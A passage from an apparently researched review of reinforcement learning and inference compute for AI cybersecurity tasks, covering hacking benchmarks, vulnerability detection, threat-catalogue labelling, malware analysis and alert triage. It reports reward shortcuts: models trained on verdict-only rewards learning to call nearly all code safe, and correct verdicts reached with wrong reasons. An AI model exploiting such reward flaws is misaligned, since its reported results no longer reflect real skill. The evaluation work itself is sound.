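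The 14 points that reinforcement learning added in that study are some of the best evidence that it can improve more than formatting. The model had already learned to use the scaffold by imitating 2,000 successful attempts, and its success rate after imitation varied by only 5 points between prompts. The added points came largely from testing more passwords and finishing long attacks in time.

The way a scaffold extracts answers can affect scores as much as training does. When Mayoral-Vilches tested Kolibri-1, a 78-billion-parameter open model, the original Cybench software credited it with 4 of 171 subtasks. Changing only the rule for finding the answer in the model's text raised the count to 9. Of the model's 50 wrong answers, 41 came from passages where it was only describing what it planned to answer, and 27 of those ended the subtask before it had run any commands. A small amount of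 training that stopped the model from writing such passages would look like a large gain in hacking ability.

Most of these studies also train and test a model in the same or nearly the same scaffold. The Cyber-Zero transcripts, for example, follow the format of the scaffold that Zhuo and colleagues later used for testing. Xiaomi instead trains in a variety of simple scaffolds, because a model trained in only one may learn strategies that depend on that scaffold's details. A good check would be to run the trained and untrained models in a scaffold that neither has seen, with several prompts and a lenient rule for reading answers. Any gain that remained would be much more likely to reflect security skill.

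## Does reinforcement learning help models judge code and threat reports?

In some security tasks, the answer is a label instead of a captured flag, such as whether a piece of code is vulnerable, what type of flaw it has, or which entry in a standard catalogue matches an attack described in a report. A program can compare the answer with a stored label, so these tasks seem well suited to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has worked well for matching text to catalogue entries. For judging code, it made models worse when the reward covered only the label, and helped only when the reward also covered the explanation.

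### Turning a label into a reward

*Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) trained four small open-weight models on 32,000 examples of 16 catalogue tasks. The main catalogues are ATT&CK, which lists attackers' techniques and the defences against them, and CWE, which lists types of software flaw. A third standard, CVSS, rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. In one example, the model reads that a missing check may let a program write outside its allotted memory. The correct answers are CWE-787, the catalogue number for that flaw, and a severity of 7.8.

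The reward always lies between 0 and 1, but its form depends on the type of answer.

| Answer | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One identifier | 1 for an exact match, otherwise 0 | An attack pattern |
| A technique that may have subtypes | 1 for an exact match, 0.5 if only the main technique matches | Answering T1542 when the label is T1542.003 earns 0.5 |
| A set of identifiers | Overlap between the two sets | Recommended defences |
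| A severity rating | 1 minus a tenth of the error | Answering 5.3 when the label is 7.8 earns 0.75 |
| The name of a hacking group | 1 for any known alias, otherwise 0 | A group with several names |

For sets, the reward is

2 × |P ∩ T| / (|P| + |T|)

where P is the predicted set, T is the correct set and the bars mean the number of items. If three defences are correct and the model lists four, two of them right, it earns 4/7, or about 0.57. Listing everything doesn't pay. All 44 defences in the catalogue would earn only 6/47, or about 0.13.

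The severity reward is easier to earn. A model that rated every vulnerability 5 would always earn at least 0.5. The reward also compares only the final ratings, although the model has to judge eight properties of the vulnerability, such as whether an attacker needs a password. A model can get several of these wrong and still earn the full reward if the errors cancel out.

The version of CWE that Alam and colleagues used has 944 entries, many of them rare, so a model rewarded for naming the exact identifier may earn nothing on all eight attempts at a question. When no attempt is fully correct, MinervaRL, their extension of GRPO, shows the answer to a slowly updated copy of the model, which writes a short explanation leading to it. A filter removes explanations that are repetitive or poorly grounded, or that refer to the answer the copy was given. The model then trains on the best remaining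 explanation, paired with the original question.

### What Minerva achieved

The table gives average scores on 12 benchmarks. The imitation column shows the better of two methods that fine-tune on correct answers from the same training tasks.

| Model | Untrained | Best imitation | GRPO | MinervaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 53.7 | 56.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.1 | 44.0 | 42.1 | 48.3 |
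| Qwen3-8B | 37.6 | 42.9 | 47.0 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.6 | 45.4 | 47.6 | 48.0 |

MinervaRL raised the average by 15.8 points over the untrained models. Much of that gain did not require reinforcement learning, because ordinary GRPO beat the best imitation method by only 2 to 4 points on three models and trailed it by 2 on the fourth. Another baseline that gives GRPO one ready-made solution per question came within 0.2 points of MinervaRL on Qwen3-8B. Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a Llama-3.1-8B model with supervised security training, scored 51.9, though its developers had not trained it on these tasks.

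On Llama-3.1-8B, MinervaRL averaged 60.2, compared with 56.0 for GRPO. This advantage also has more than one source. When Alam and colleagues replaced MinervaRL's explanations with bare answers, the average fell to 57.8. Unfiltered explanations also scored 57.8, so explanations seem to have helped only after filtering, although each version was trained only once.

Another weakness is that the study chose which version of each model to test using 900 questions that also appear in five of the benchmarks. Without those questions, MinervaRL still beat GRPO on those benchmarks by 8 to 12 points for three models, but lost by 1.3 points for Qwen3-4B.

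Four of the 12 benchmarks test kinds of task that the models had practised, such as naming the flaw behind a vulnerability. The other eight test different kinds, such as answering multiple-choice questions and extracting names from reports, though one closely resembles a training task. In that benchmark, models identify the ATT&CK technique that a rule from the company Elastic is designed to detect, and the training included the same task with rules from Microsoft, Splunk and a public collection. The next table leaves this benchmark out.

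| Model | Gain from MinervaRL on four practised tasks | Gain on seven other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +24.6 | +2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +41.5 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.7 | +17.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | +9.4 | +26.3 |

The Llama models hardly improved outside the practised tasks. The Qwen models improved a lot, probably because Alam and colleagues started from versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. On a test that required names in a strict data format, Qwen3-4B scored 1.2% before training and 28.0% after training on other tasks. The scoring program treats an unreadable answer as empty, so this gain, though useful, seems to come more from learning to answer in the right format than from learning about threats.

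Format also explains part of the largest gain on practised tasks, Llama-3.2-3B's 41.5 points. Its score on severity ratings rose from 2.8% to 77.1%, which accounts for 18.6 of those points. The untrained model most likely scored so low because it seldom wrote a valid rating. Llama-3.1-8B's improvement from 76.0% to 87.6% is easier to interpret because its average error fell from about 1.8 to 1.0 on the ten-point severity scale.

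### When the right label rewards the wrong reason

A model is more likely to guess correctly when asked whether code is vulnerable or safe than when choosing from a catalogue of hundreds of entries. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, checked how often a correct verdict came with a correct explanation. Of 400 answers by the small model Qwen3-4B about code known to be vulnerable, 138 called the code vulnerable, but only 16 named the right type of flaw or a closely related one. In 9 of those 16, the explanation had nothing to do with the real flaw. In another 8 cases, the model explained the flaw correctly but gave it the wrong type.

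Only 15 of the 138 correct verdicts had a correct explanation. A reward based on the verdict would have reinforced the other 123 too. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) had already criticised existing evaluations for ignoring models' reasons.

Li and colleagues then used both kinds of label as rewards for a model that had first learned by imitation. GRPO with a reward based on the verdict made the model worse. A reward based on the type of flaw did more harm, because the model learned to classify nearly everything as safe.

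A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. Let v be the probability that the code is vulnerable, and q the chance that the model names the right type if it is. Answering "safe" earns 1 − 2v on average, while reporting a flaw earns 2vq − 1. Reporting pays better only if

v > 1 / (1 + q)

With q at 16/138, or about 12%, the model should report a flaw only when it estimates the probability of one at about 90% or higher. Its estimate will seldom be that high in a training set where half the code is safe.

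Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, independently found the same problem. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model by imitation and then added GRPO. Their reward gave most credit for the right verdict and type, and some for the right verdict alone. The model still increasingly answered "safe" and missed many more vulnerabilities. They used only examples that the much larger teacher models got wrong, so the difficulty may have contributed. They left reinforcement learning out of their main training method.

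### Rewarding the explanation

Alternatively, a second language model can judge the explanation. In Li and colleagues' set-up, the judge receives the public description of the vulnerability and the code change that fixed it, and decides whether the explanation identifies the real cause. A more detailed version gives 40% of the weight to the type of flaw, 20% to its location and 40% to the reasoning, so a lucky guess at the type still earns 0.4, compared with 1 for a full explanation.

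The models were tested on pairs of functions written in C or C++, each pair consisting of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. To succeed on a pair, a model must explain the flaw in the vulnerable version and recognise that the repaired version no longer has it.

| Model | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 7.5% |
| After imitation | 15.0% |
| After training on fixed pairs of good and bad answers | 16.9% |
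| After an earlier GRPO method that rewards the verdict | 11.5% |
| After GRPO with the detailed explanation reward | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the much larger teacher | 21.6% |

The explanation reward improved the model's results, but the model still failed on almost four pairs in five. In 69% of pairs, it did not find the target flaw in either version. The reinforcement learning took about 384 GPU-hours, compared with 16 for all the other training.

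This only works if the judge is accurate. GPT-4.1 mini wrongly accepted 59 of 400 answers. Most of those 59 named a plausible type of flaw but gave the wrong reason for it. GPT-OSS-120B, the judge used for training, made one mistake in 400. A model might also learn to write answers that only its training judge would accept, but when Li and colleagues rescored the results with a different judge, the share of correct pairs barely changed, from 21.1% to 20.9%.

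*VULPO*, by Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), uses a similar reward but gives extra weight to answers that are harder to get right, to discourage the model from defaulting to "safe". It reports 22.6% on a similar set of pairs. The two studies share several researchers and start from the same model, so they don't independently confirm each other.

GRPO did much worse when the model wasn't first trained to imitate examples, but too much imitation training reduced the benefit. Five passes through the examples instead of three lowered the final score by 9%, apparently because the model had stopped trying different lines of reasoning.

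Selecting examples of medium difficulty helped with hacking puzzles but hurt here. Dropping every pair that the model always or never judged correctly lowered the score from 18.8% to 16.0%. One likely reason is that the filter counted a pair as correct only if the model judged both halves correctly. It may therefore have dropped pairs where the model sometimes got one half right, which is enough for GRPO to learn from.

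The source of the imitation examples made an even larger difference. Models trained on explanations from a teacher that had to find the flaw itself judged three times as many pairs correctly as models whose teacher had seen the answer. The second group had learned to invent vulnerability numbers that appeared nowhere in the code. Explanations written from the answer did help in Minerva, but Minerva filtered out those that revealed that the teacher had seen the answer and used the rest only as a small supplement to reinforcement learning.

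### Noisy labels and duplicated code

To build many vulnerability datasets, researchers find a code change that fixed a vulnerability and label every function it touched as vulnerable. This mislabels some functions, because developers often tidy up other code in the same change. *R2Vul* (Weyssow, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists estimates of label accuracy from earlier work: 25% for the BigVul dataset, 51.7% for CVEFixes, 60% for DiverseVul and 92% for PrimeVul.

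If the errors in DiverseVul are all safe functions labelled vulnerable, a perfect detector would appear to miss 40% of the dataset's vulnerabilities. Reinforcement learning on the same labels would penalise the model for correctly judging those functions safe. Averaging over more attempts can't correct this, because every attempt at a mislabelled function is scored against the same wrong label.

Weyssow and colleagues had GPT-4o recheck their labels and kept only functions that it rated directly responsible for a vulnerability. Together with removing duplicates, test code and very long functions, this cut the number of vulnerable JavaScript functions from 20,076 to 1,093. Three security experts then reviewed 100 of the remaining functions, and a majority agreed with the label for 93 of them.

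"Safe" labels are uncertain too. A function is labeled safe once its known flaw is repaired, but the repair may be incomplete or the function may have another, unreported flaw. Li and colleagues therefore do not count a model's report of a different flaw in repaired code as a false alarm. This avoids penalizing the model for finding a real flaw, but it gives the lowest possible estimate of the false alarm rate.

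Duplicated code causes a different error. Developers copy functions between projects, and datasets overlap, so a test function may also appear in the training data, and the model may recall its label instead of judging the code. Weyssow and colleagues removed exact copies, so a copy with one renamed variable would remain. Nie and colleagues were stricter and removed any example that shared 20 consecutive tokens with another.

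Testing a model on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions offers some protection against high scores from recognition alone. A model that recognises a function but overlooks the repair gives both versions the same verdict, so it gets half the verdicts right but never both in a pair.

The mix of vulnerable and safe examples in a test set can also make a score look better than it is. F1 combines the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that are real. If half the examples are vulnerable, a model that calls everything vulnerable gets an F1 score of 67%. One earlier detector in Weyssow and colleagues' comparison did almost this. Their own 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 76.8% on C code, only about 10 points above that baseline.

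### New flaws, languages and projects

R2Vul is a preference method, although its title mentions reinforcement learning. For each function, a teacher model writes a correct explanation and a convincing wrong one, and a student model learns to prefer the correct one. The student never receives a score for its own answers.

Weyssow and colleagues tested whether R2Vul helps with vulnerabilities whose public records were absent from training. For records the model had seen, R2Vul found 85.1% of the vulnerable functions and plain imitation found 75.1%. For new records, R2Vul found 86.1% (167 of 194) and imitation found 87.1% (169 of 194), so the test gives no evidence that R2Vul's advantage transfers. However, both methods did better on new records than on familiar ones, so the new ones were probably easier.

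On a separate set of Java functions, R2Vul found 50 of 53 vulnerabilities, and the model trained by imitation found 47. Java was one of the five training languages, so this tests new vulnerabilities but not a new language. When the Java test had ten safe functions for every vulnerable one, R2Vul's F1 fell from 85% to 39%. If it still found 92% of the vulnerabilities, only about one in four of the functions it flagged was vulnerable. Vulnerable functions are likely to be even rarer in most real projects.

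Nie and colleagues report that VulnLLM-R, which had no Java in its training examples, generalised to Java and to types of flaw it had not trained on. The Java test comes from Juliet, a collection of artificial programs. The model had trained on Juliet's C and C++ versions, so it may have recognised familiar patterns in a new language. With a scaffold that fetches related code, the model also found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in five maintained projects. This is better evidence that the training transfers, but the model was trained by imitation, without reinforcement learning.

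Li and colleagues tested both models on their own pairs of functions. R2Vul's 7-billion-parameter version judged 3.8% of pairs correctly and VulnLLM-R 5.1%, both below the untrained Qwen3-4B at 7.5%. The models had different starting points, which makes that comparison a little unfair. But when Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with R2Vul's method, its score fell to 5.4%. Their own model has not had an equally hard test. Its test vulnerabilities are newer than its training ones, but both can come from the same projects.

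Transfer was also limited on tasks where a program can execute the answer. Normann and colleagues' model mostly failed on the one kind of weakness left out of its training. Kong and colleagues' model gained more on unfamiliar penetration tests than the Llama models did on unfamiliar tasks in Minerva, but the tasks and models differ too much to show that execution caused the better transfer. Still, a successful attack on a new machine is stronger evidence of skill than a correct verdict on a new function, because the verdict may be a guess.

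Some judgements can be turned into tasks whose answers can be checked more reliably. Xiaomi does this by asking for an input that triggers the flaw, and a repair can at least be tested. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) describes Vul-R2, a model that learns to explain and repair flaws in C and C++ code, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This approach works less well for threat reports, where the right answer depends on how people have organised the catalogue.

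## Does more computation or training help with malware analysis and incident investigation?

Extra computation has helped agents a great deal when they use tools to take programs apart, but much less reliably when they search logs. There is little evidence about reinforcement learning for either task. The largest study used it to train a model to sort security alerts, and the results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning was about as accurate.

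### What an analyst has to infer

Malware usually arrives as a compiled program without its source code. An analyst can reverse-engineer it, often with a decompiler, which turns machine code back into something like source code. The analyst can also run it in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records which processes the program starts, which files it changes and which internet addresses it contacts.

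Neither method directly shows what the program is for. Software that gives someone remote control of a computer may be a trojan or a support tool, and the analyst has to decide which from many small clues. Axios' *Microsoft unveils AI agent that can autonomously detect malware* (2025) describes such judgements about intent as a particular weakness of AI.

An analyst who overlooks a hidden function gets no error message, whereas a broken exploit visibly fails. Even a finished report is difficult to grade. *TRIAGE-CPG* (2026) tests models that classify files within a limited budget. It uses another language model to compare their reports with evidence from VirusTotal, a service that collects antivirus results. For malicious files, the reports agreed with this evidence on the program's capabilities in 75–96% of cases, but on the type of malware in only 56–76%. For benign files, an average of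 35% of reports claimed more than the evidence supported.

### Questions about sandbox reports

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) avoids the grading problem by using multiple-choice questions. Researchers from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike ran Windows malware in a sandbox and produced 609 questions about the resulting reports. A language model drafted these questions, and security experts checked and edited them. A second set has 588 questions about 45 published threat reports, such as which techniques an attacker used.

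A question can have several correct options, and a model gets credit only if it selects all of them and nothing else. The models answered 23–34% of the malware questions correctly, compared with less than 1% for random guessing. On threat reports, they scored 43–53% when given the pages as images and 5 to 10 points higher when given extracted text.

Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did not show the large advantage they have in coding and mathematics. This result is more striking because the scoring should magnify small improvements. If mistakes were independent, a model that judged each of ten options correctly 90% of the time would get full marks on about 35% of questions, and one that did so 93% of the time would get full marks on about 48%. Deason and colleagues suggest that models need training on security data and security reasoning.

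However, this comparison was between different models, each at its default settings, so it doesn't show what happens when the same model thinks for longer. The models also had no tools and could only reread the report.

These scores are out of date, since they predate GPT-5 and Claude 4. In a 2026 test on 478 of the malware questions, *CT0* reports a score of 20.3% for a small Qwen model without security training. Among the methods it compared, only a limited amount of thinking beat a short direct answer. Picking out the relevant evidence first did not improve accuracy and nearly doubled the time per report. So some extra thinking can help even on these malware questions, at least for a small model.

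### Taking the program apart

Project Ire, which Microsoft announced in August 2025, analyzes the file itself. It reconstructs the program's structure, examines important functions one by one with decompilers and other tools, and records the evidence for each claim. The table shows its results on two sets of files. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that the agent flags.

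| Test files | Precision | Recall | Benign files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 files awaiting expert review | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

The second test is much closer to real work because Microsoft's other automated tools had failed to classify the files, and the files were all newer than the language models' training data. The three percentages imply that about 55% of the files, or roughly 2,200, were malicious. Project Ire found fewer than 600 of those and missed about 1,600. Its "malicious" verdicts were reliable enough to act on, but a "benign" verdict was very weak evidence that a file was safe.

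Expert labels can also be wrong. A Microsoft research manager told Help Net Security that the company's Project Ire agent had sometimes contradicted a human expert and turned out to be right. Training on the expert's labels would have penalized the agent for correct answers in those cases.

Microsoft planned to use the prototype in its Defender security product under the name Binary Analyzer. Its announcement doesn't compare different amounts of computation, so it doesn't show whether a longer analysis would have found more of the malware the prototype missed.

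Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) do make that comparison in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, using a reverse-engineering benchmark called SRE-Bench. They wrote 19 programs from scratch, so that no model could have seen them in training, and compiled them into 262 versions, many with strong protection against analysis. Four of the programs are harmless imitations of malware. For these, the agent has to write a tool that removes six kinds of malicious activity, including a fake cryptocurrency miner and file-encrypting ransomware, without damaging the user's data. A grading program infects a sandbox, runs the tool and checks what is left.

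More reasoning made a very large difference in tests without spending limits or safety filters. The table shows the share of versions on which a single attempt completed all six tasks.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Fully solved | Output tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | 5.8% | 28,900 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 16.7% | 70,900 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 41.2% | 143,300 |
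| GPT-5.6 Sol | Maximum | 55.8% | 241,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 52.3% | 20,700 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 88.0% | 69,700 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 16 percentage points each time its output doubled. But GPT-6 Astra did nearly as well with a twelfth of the tokens, so improving results by using a better model took fewer tokens than having the same model write more.

These figures cover games, file formats, network protocols and device firmware as well as malware, which was among the hardest. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved the malware versions in about 20% of attempts, compared with 94% for network protocols. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 88%. The sweep therefore shows that reasoning helps with reverse engineering in general, but not how much of the gain came from malware.

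The agents received no feedback on their scores during a run, so extra computation can help without it. But they could check many of their guesses by examining the program with debuggers and other tools. They also knew to look for malicious behavior, because their task was to clean up after a malicious program, whereas Project Ire had to decide whether a program was malicious.

Knowing what to look for helps a lot. Adding one sentence about how the clean-up would be graded raised Claude Opus 5.5's overall result from 76.3% to 82.1%. Malware makes up 64 of the 262 versions, so if the whole gain came from malware, the score on those versions rose by about 24 points.

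Running several attempts helps less than the success rate implies, because a defender still has to pick a correct solution. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the 262 versions at least once in four attempts, but it produced both correct and incorrect solutions for 69 of them. Spence and colleagues did not test whether the model could tell which solutions were correct. A defender who picked the wrong clean-up tool might leave the malware running or delete useful files.

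### Reinforcement learning for malware and alerts

Decompiled code is easy to check automatically. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) uses GRPO and rewards a model if its recovered source code recompiles and behaves like the original program. *SoK* (2026), which examines how reliably models recover source code, lists a similar system, RLDecompiler. Better decompilation should make malware easier to read, but the automatic check doesn't test whether the code is malicious.

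*SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026) comes closer to an analyst's job. It trains models to judge malicious scripts and extract indicators of compromise, such as addresses that defenders can search for or block. Its reward has five weighted parts. If each part runs from 0 to 1, the accuracy and completeness of the indicators are worth 8 of the 11.5 points, and the verdict is worth only 1. A lucky guess of "malicious" therefore earns little reward, which avoids the main problem with rewarding only the verdict.

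Work like this is still rare. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, found only two papers on malware and called malware research the least developed area.

The evidence is better for alert triage, the first step in many investigations. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) used 388,336 alerts from Windows computers, collected from a large security operations centre at a cybersecurity company. Analysts, who take about an hour to review an alert, had labelled each one as malicious or benign. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model to reason about an alert before giving its verdict, with a reward of 1 for the right label in the right format and 0 otherwise.

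The table shows results on alerts from a later week. In self-training, the model imitated reasoning that led to the right label, including some explanations written with the correct label already known. The last column shows the share of malicious alerts the system caught with high confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | Malicious alerts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised prompt only | 66.1% | 42.4% |
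| Self-training | 76.0% | 44.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.7% | 44.8% |
| Self-training, then reinforcement learning | 82.6% | 53.0% |

Reinforcement learning clearly made this model more accurate. It also reduced computation by shortening the model's reasoning from 426 tokens to under 300. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model with no training on these alerts, scored only 66.6% on a sample of 1,000.

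The task may not have needed reinforcement learning. Khanna and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model to label alerts without reasoning. They don't report its overall accuracy, but it correctly labelled at least 75.6% of benign alerts and 88.6% of malicious ones. If about 40% of alerts were benign, as their sample implies, its overall accuracy was at least 83%, slightly above the reasoning model's.

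The reasoning model did catch more malicious alerts at very high precision (53.0% at 98.9% precision, compared with 45.7% at 98.1% for the simpler model). Its written reasoning may also help analysts, though the study didn't measure this.

In early experiments, a prompt alone also came close to the final model, with about 87.5% validation accuracy against 87.7% after training. An automatic prompt optimiser achieved this by writing fixed numerical rules, such as calling an alert benign if the program was common enough. Khanna and colleagues reasonably rejected the rules as brittle and unhelpful to analysts. But if such rules can score almost as well as a trained model, a high score is weak evidence that a model has learned to investigate.

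The results also got worse within weeks. The researchers set a confidence threshold at which 98% of alerts marked benign were benign, because analysts were comfortable closing alerts automatically at that level. In the later test week, that share fell to 90.8%, so about one in eleven automatically closed alerts would have been a real threat, instead of one in fifty.

### The same agents on puzzles and investigations

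Kassianik and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of how computation affects attack and defence. They ran the same scaffold on Cybench's hacking puzzles and on the log investigations in BOTS v1, changing only the tools. Each BOTS question is worth a set number of points, with a deduction for each hint given after a wrong answer. For 23 of the 31 questions, the researchers supplied the answers to earlier questions, which makes the exercise easier than investigating from scratch.

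Every agent attempted every task three times, usually with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. The researchers then calculated what each agent would have scored with a limit of $0.80 by counting any attempt that cost more as a failure.

| Model | Cybench, $0.80 | Cybench, full run | BOTS, $0.80 | BOTS, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
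| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | no higher budget tested | 73.8% | 77.8% |

The contrast is clearest for DeepSeek v4 Flash. As spending rose above $0.80, its success rate on Cybench increased by about 10 points, to 86.4% in the main results, while its BOTS score did not change. In a second BOTS run with a limit of $4.20, its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%, which is well within the margin of error.

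Kassianik and colleagues conclude that investigations depend more on disciplined tool use than on a larger budget. The other models' results only partly support this. GPT-5.5 gained more from the larger budget on BOTS than on Cybench, probably because it had already solved nearly all of Cybench for less than $0.80.

The two benchmarks also count different costs, since Cybench includes only spending on the model while BOTS includes data purchases as well. On BOTS, the ownership history of one internet domain costs $1.29, so a single purchase takes an attempt past $0.80 even if the model has reasoned very little. Some of GPT-5.5's gain could have come from such purchases.

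### Why did the larger budget do so little?

Doubling the limit did not double the computation because most attempts never came near even the lower limit. DeepSeek v4 Flash cost $43.50 over 93 attempts with the lower limit and $39.29 with the higher one, or less than 50 cents per attempt in both cases.

Another limit, of 250 messages per BOTS attempt, may have mattered more. It stopped 8 attempts with the lower budget and 14 with the higher one. With the higher budget, Flash gave the right answer in about 76 of 93 attempts. If all 14 stopped attempts failed, they account for most of its about 17 failures. The experiment therefore can't show how Flash would have done with more messages, though attempts that long had probably gone wrong well before they were stopped.

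For other models, a ceiling partly explains the smaller gains on BOTS. Claude Opus 4.8 already had 91.3% of the BOTS points at $0.80, so it could gain at most 8.7 more. It gained 2.6 points on BOTS and 18.8 on Cybench, but as shares of the points still available, the gains were much closer, at 30% and 42%. BOTS also seems easier for weaker models. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 75.2% there but only 29.1% on Cybench, although with a lower budget. A ceiling doesn't explain Flash's result, because Flash had about as much room to improve on BOTS as on Cybench and gained nothing on BOTS.

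The difficulty of checking answers could explain why Flash did not improve, though there is some evidence against this. A captured flag usually has a recognisable format, but the answer to a log question may be an ordinary internet address that looks no different from a wrong one, so an agent may submit the wrong address with plenty of budget left. However, the hints on BOTS give the agent some guidance, and Flash's interrupted attempts suggest that it often failed by searching for too long rather than stopping too soon.

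The evidence on tool use is suggestive. Opus averaged between six and seven tool calls per attempt and scored 93.9%, while Flash averaged 48 and scored 73.0%. This doesn't prove that making fewer calls improves scores, since an agent that cannot find the answer will keep searching, and Opus could earn half the points without any tools. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.5 made similar numbers of calls, yet Terra scored 11 points higher.

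*CortexCTI* (2026) tested the effect of better tools by keeping the model fixed and replacing a collection of raw files with a single organised interface to threat intelligence. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 0.483 to 0.743, above the 0.609 that GPT-5.4 scored with the raw files, and its average number of tool calls fell from 12.3 to 5.5. Finding the right information was evidently a large part of the difficulty, and better tools made that easier without a larger budget.

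Extra reasoning can help with defence on other investigation benchmarks. For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) generated 7,542 questions from simulated attacks on a Microsoft cloud network, whose logs fill 57 tables. Scores include credit for intermediate steps. SC Media reports that GPT-5 averaged 37.5% with low reasoning effort and 56.2% with high effort, a far larger gain than any in the BOTS results. Security Risk Advisors' *Examining the ExCYTIn-Bench Approach for Benchmarking AI Incident Response Capabilities* reports that combining several inference methods raised the older GPT-4o's score from 26% to 56.3%.

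On CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that includes cloud threat detection, medium reasoning effort beat high effort in three successive generations of GPT-5 models. On BOTS, high effort raised GPT-5.5's score by only 0.4 points. One possible reason is that extra reasoning helps an agent plan a difficult search but adds little after the agent has found the right record or settled on a wrong one.

*DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures finding evidence separately from using it. Agents must reconstruct attacks from logs as an ordered series of steps, each supported by specific records. The best set-up completed 39.6% of the 849 steps without an error at that step or an earlier stage of the work. On long attacks with irrelevant records removed, Qwen3-32B retrieved evidence for 86% of the steps but scored 0.25 for grouping that evidence correctly. More searching could have added evidence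 for at most the remaining 14% of steps. For larger models, the main difficulty was putting the evidence in the right order, which a bigger budget for log searches would not obviously fix.

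## Does training teach new skills, or make existing ones more reliable?

Training can raise a model's score by enabling it to solve new tasks, or by making it more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. One attempt per task isn't enough to distinguish these. If a model solves a puzzle in 1% of attempts before training and 90% afterwards, a test with one attempt will usually show a failure followed by a success, as if the model had learned something new. But with 256 attempts, the untrained model would have had a 92% chance of solving the puzzle at least once.

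If training only makes existing skills more reliable, an attacker who has a good automatic check can get similar results from a model without that training by paying for more attempts. Evaluators could also run today's models many times to find out what later training might make routine.

### The argument from many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

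For example, suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and the untrained model solves one in 10% of attempts and the other in 2%. Training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero, so the average success rate rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each task, the untrained model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

The average success rate hides this loss. Roberts, Cho and colleagues point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) that calculating pass@k from a benchmark's average success rate overstates it. In the example, the trained model's average of 45% would suggest near-certain success within 256 attempts, but its true pass@256 is 50%.

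Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern develop during training. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the untrained model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model solved. The untrained model was also fairly likely to write the trained model's answers, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

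A model given hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem may guess the right answer, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved. On one benchmark, the untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. Results in programming followed the same pattern, and guessing is even less plausible there because a solution must pass a set of tests.

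The trained model seems to do worse than the untrained model at large k partly because training makes its answers less varied. Making its output more random improved its results, but they were still worse at large k than the untrained model's. The choice of algorithm made little difference. With all six reinforcement learning methods tested, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the untrained model's pass@256, so training captured only part of the possible gain in reliability.

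By contrast, a model trained by distillation, which means learning to imitate a stronger model, beat the original model at every number of attempts. This suggests that distillation can teach a model new skills. Many of the largest gains on security puzzles came from this kind of training.

### Can longer training extend a model's reach?

Yue and colleagues tested the methods and training runs available in early 2025 and left open whether much longer training would change the result. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar argument about training with a curriculum.

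*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports evidence for both sides. It examined 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. However, its average success rate per attempt was 23.5%, so these problems were far from the limit of its ability. In another experiment, training for 2,000 more steps after progress seemed to have stopped raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% on a measure that did not depend on formatting.

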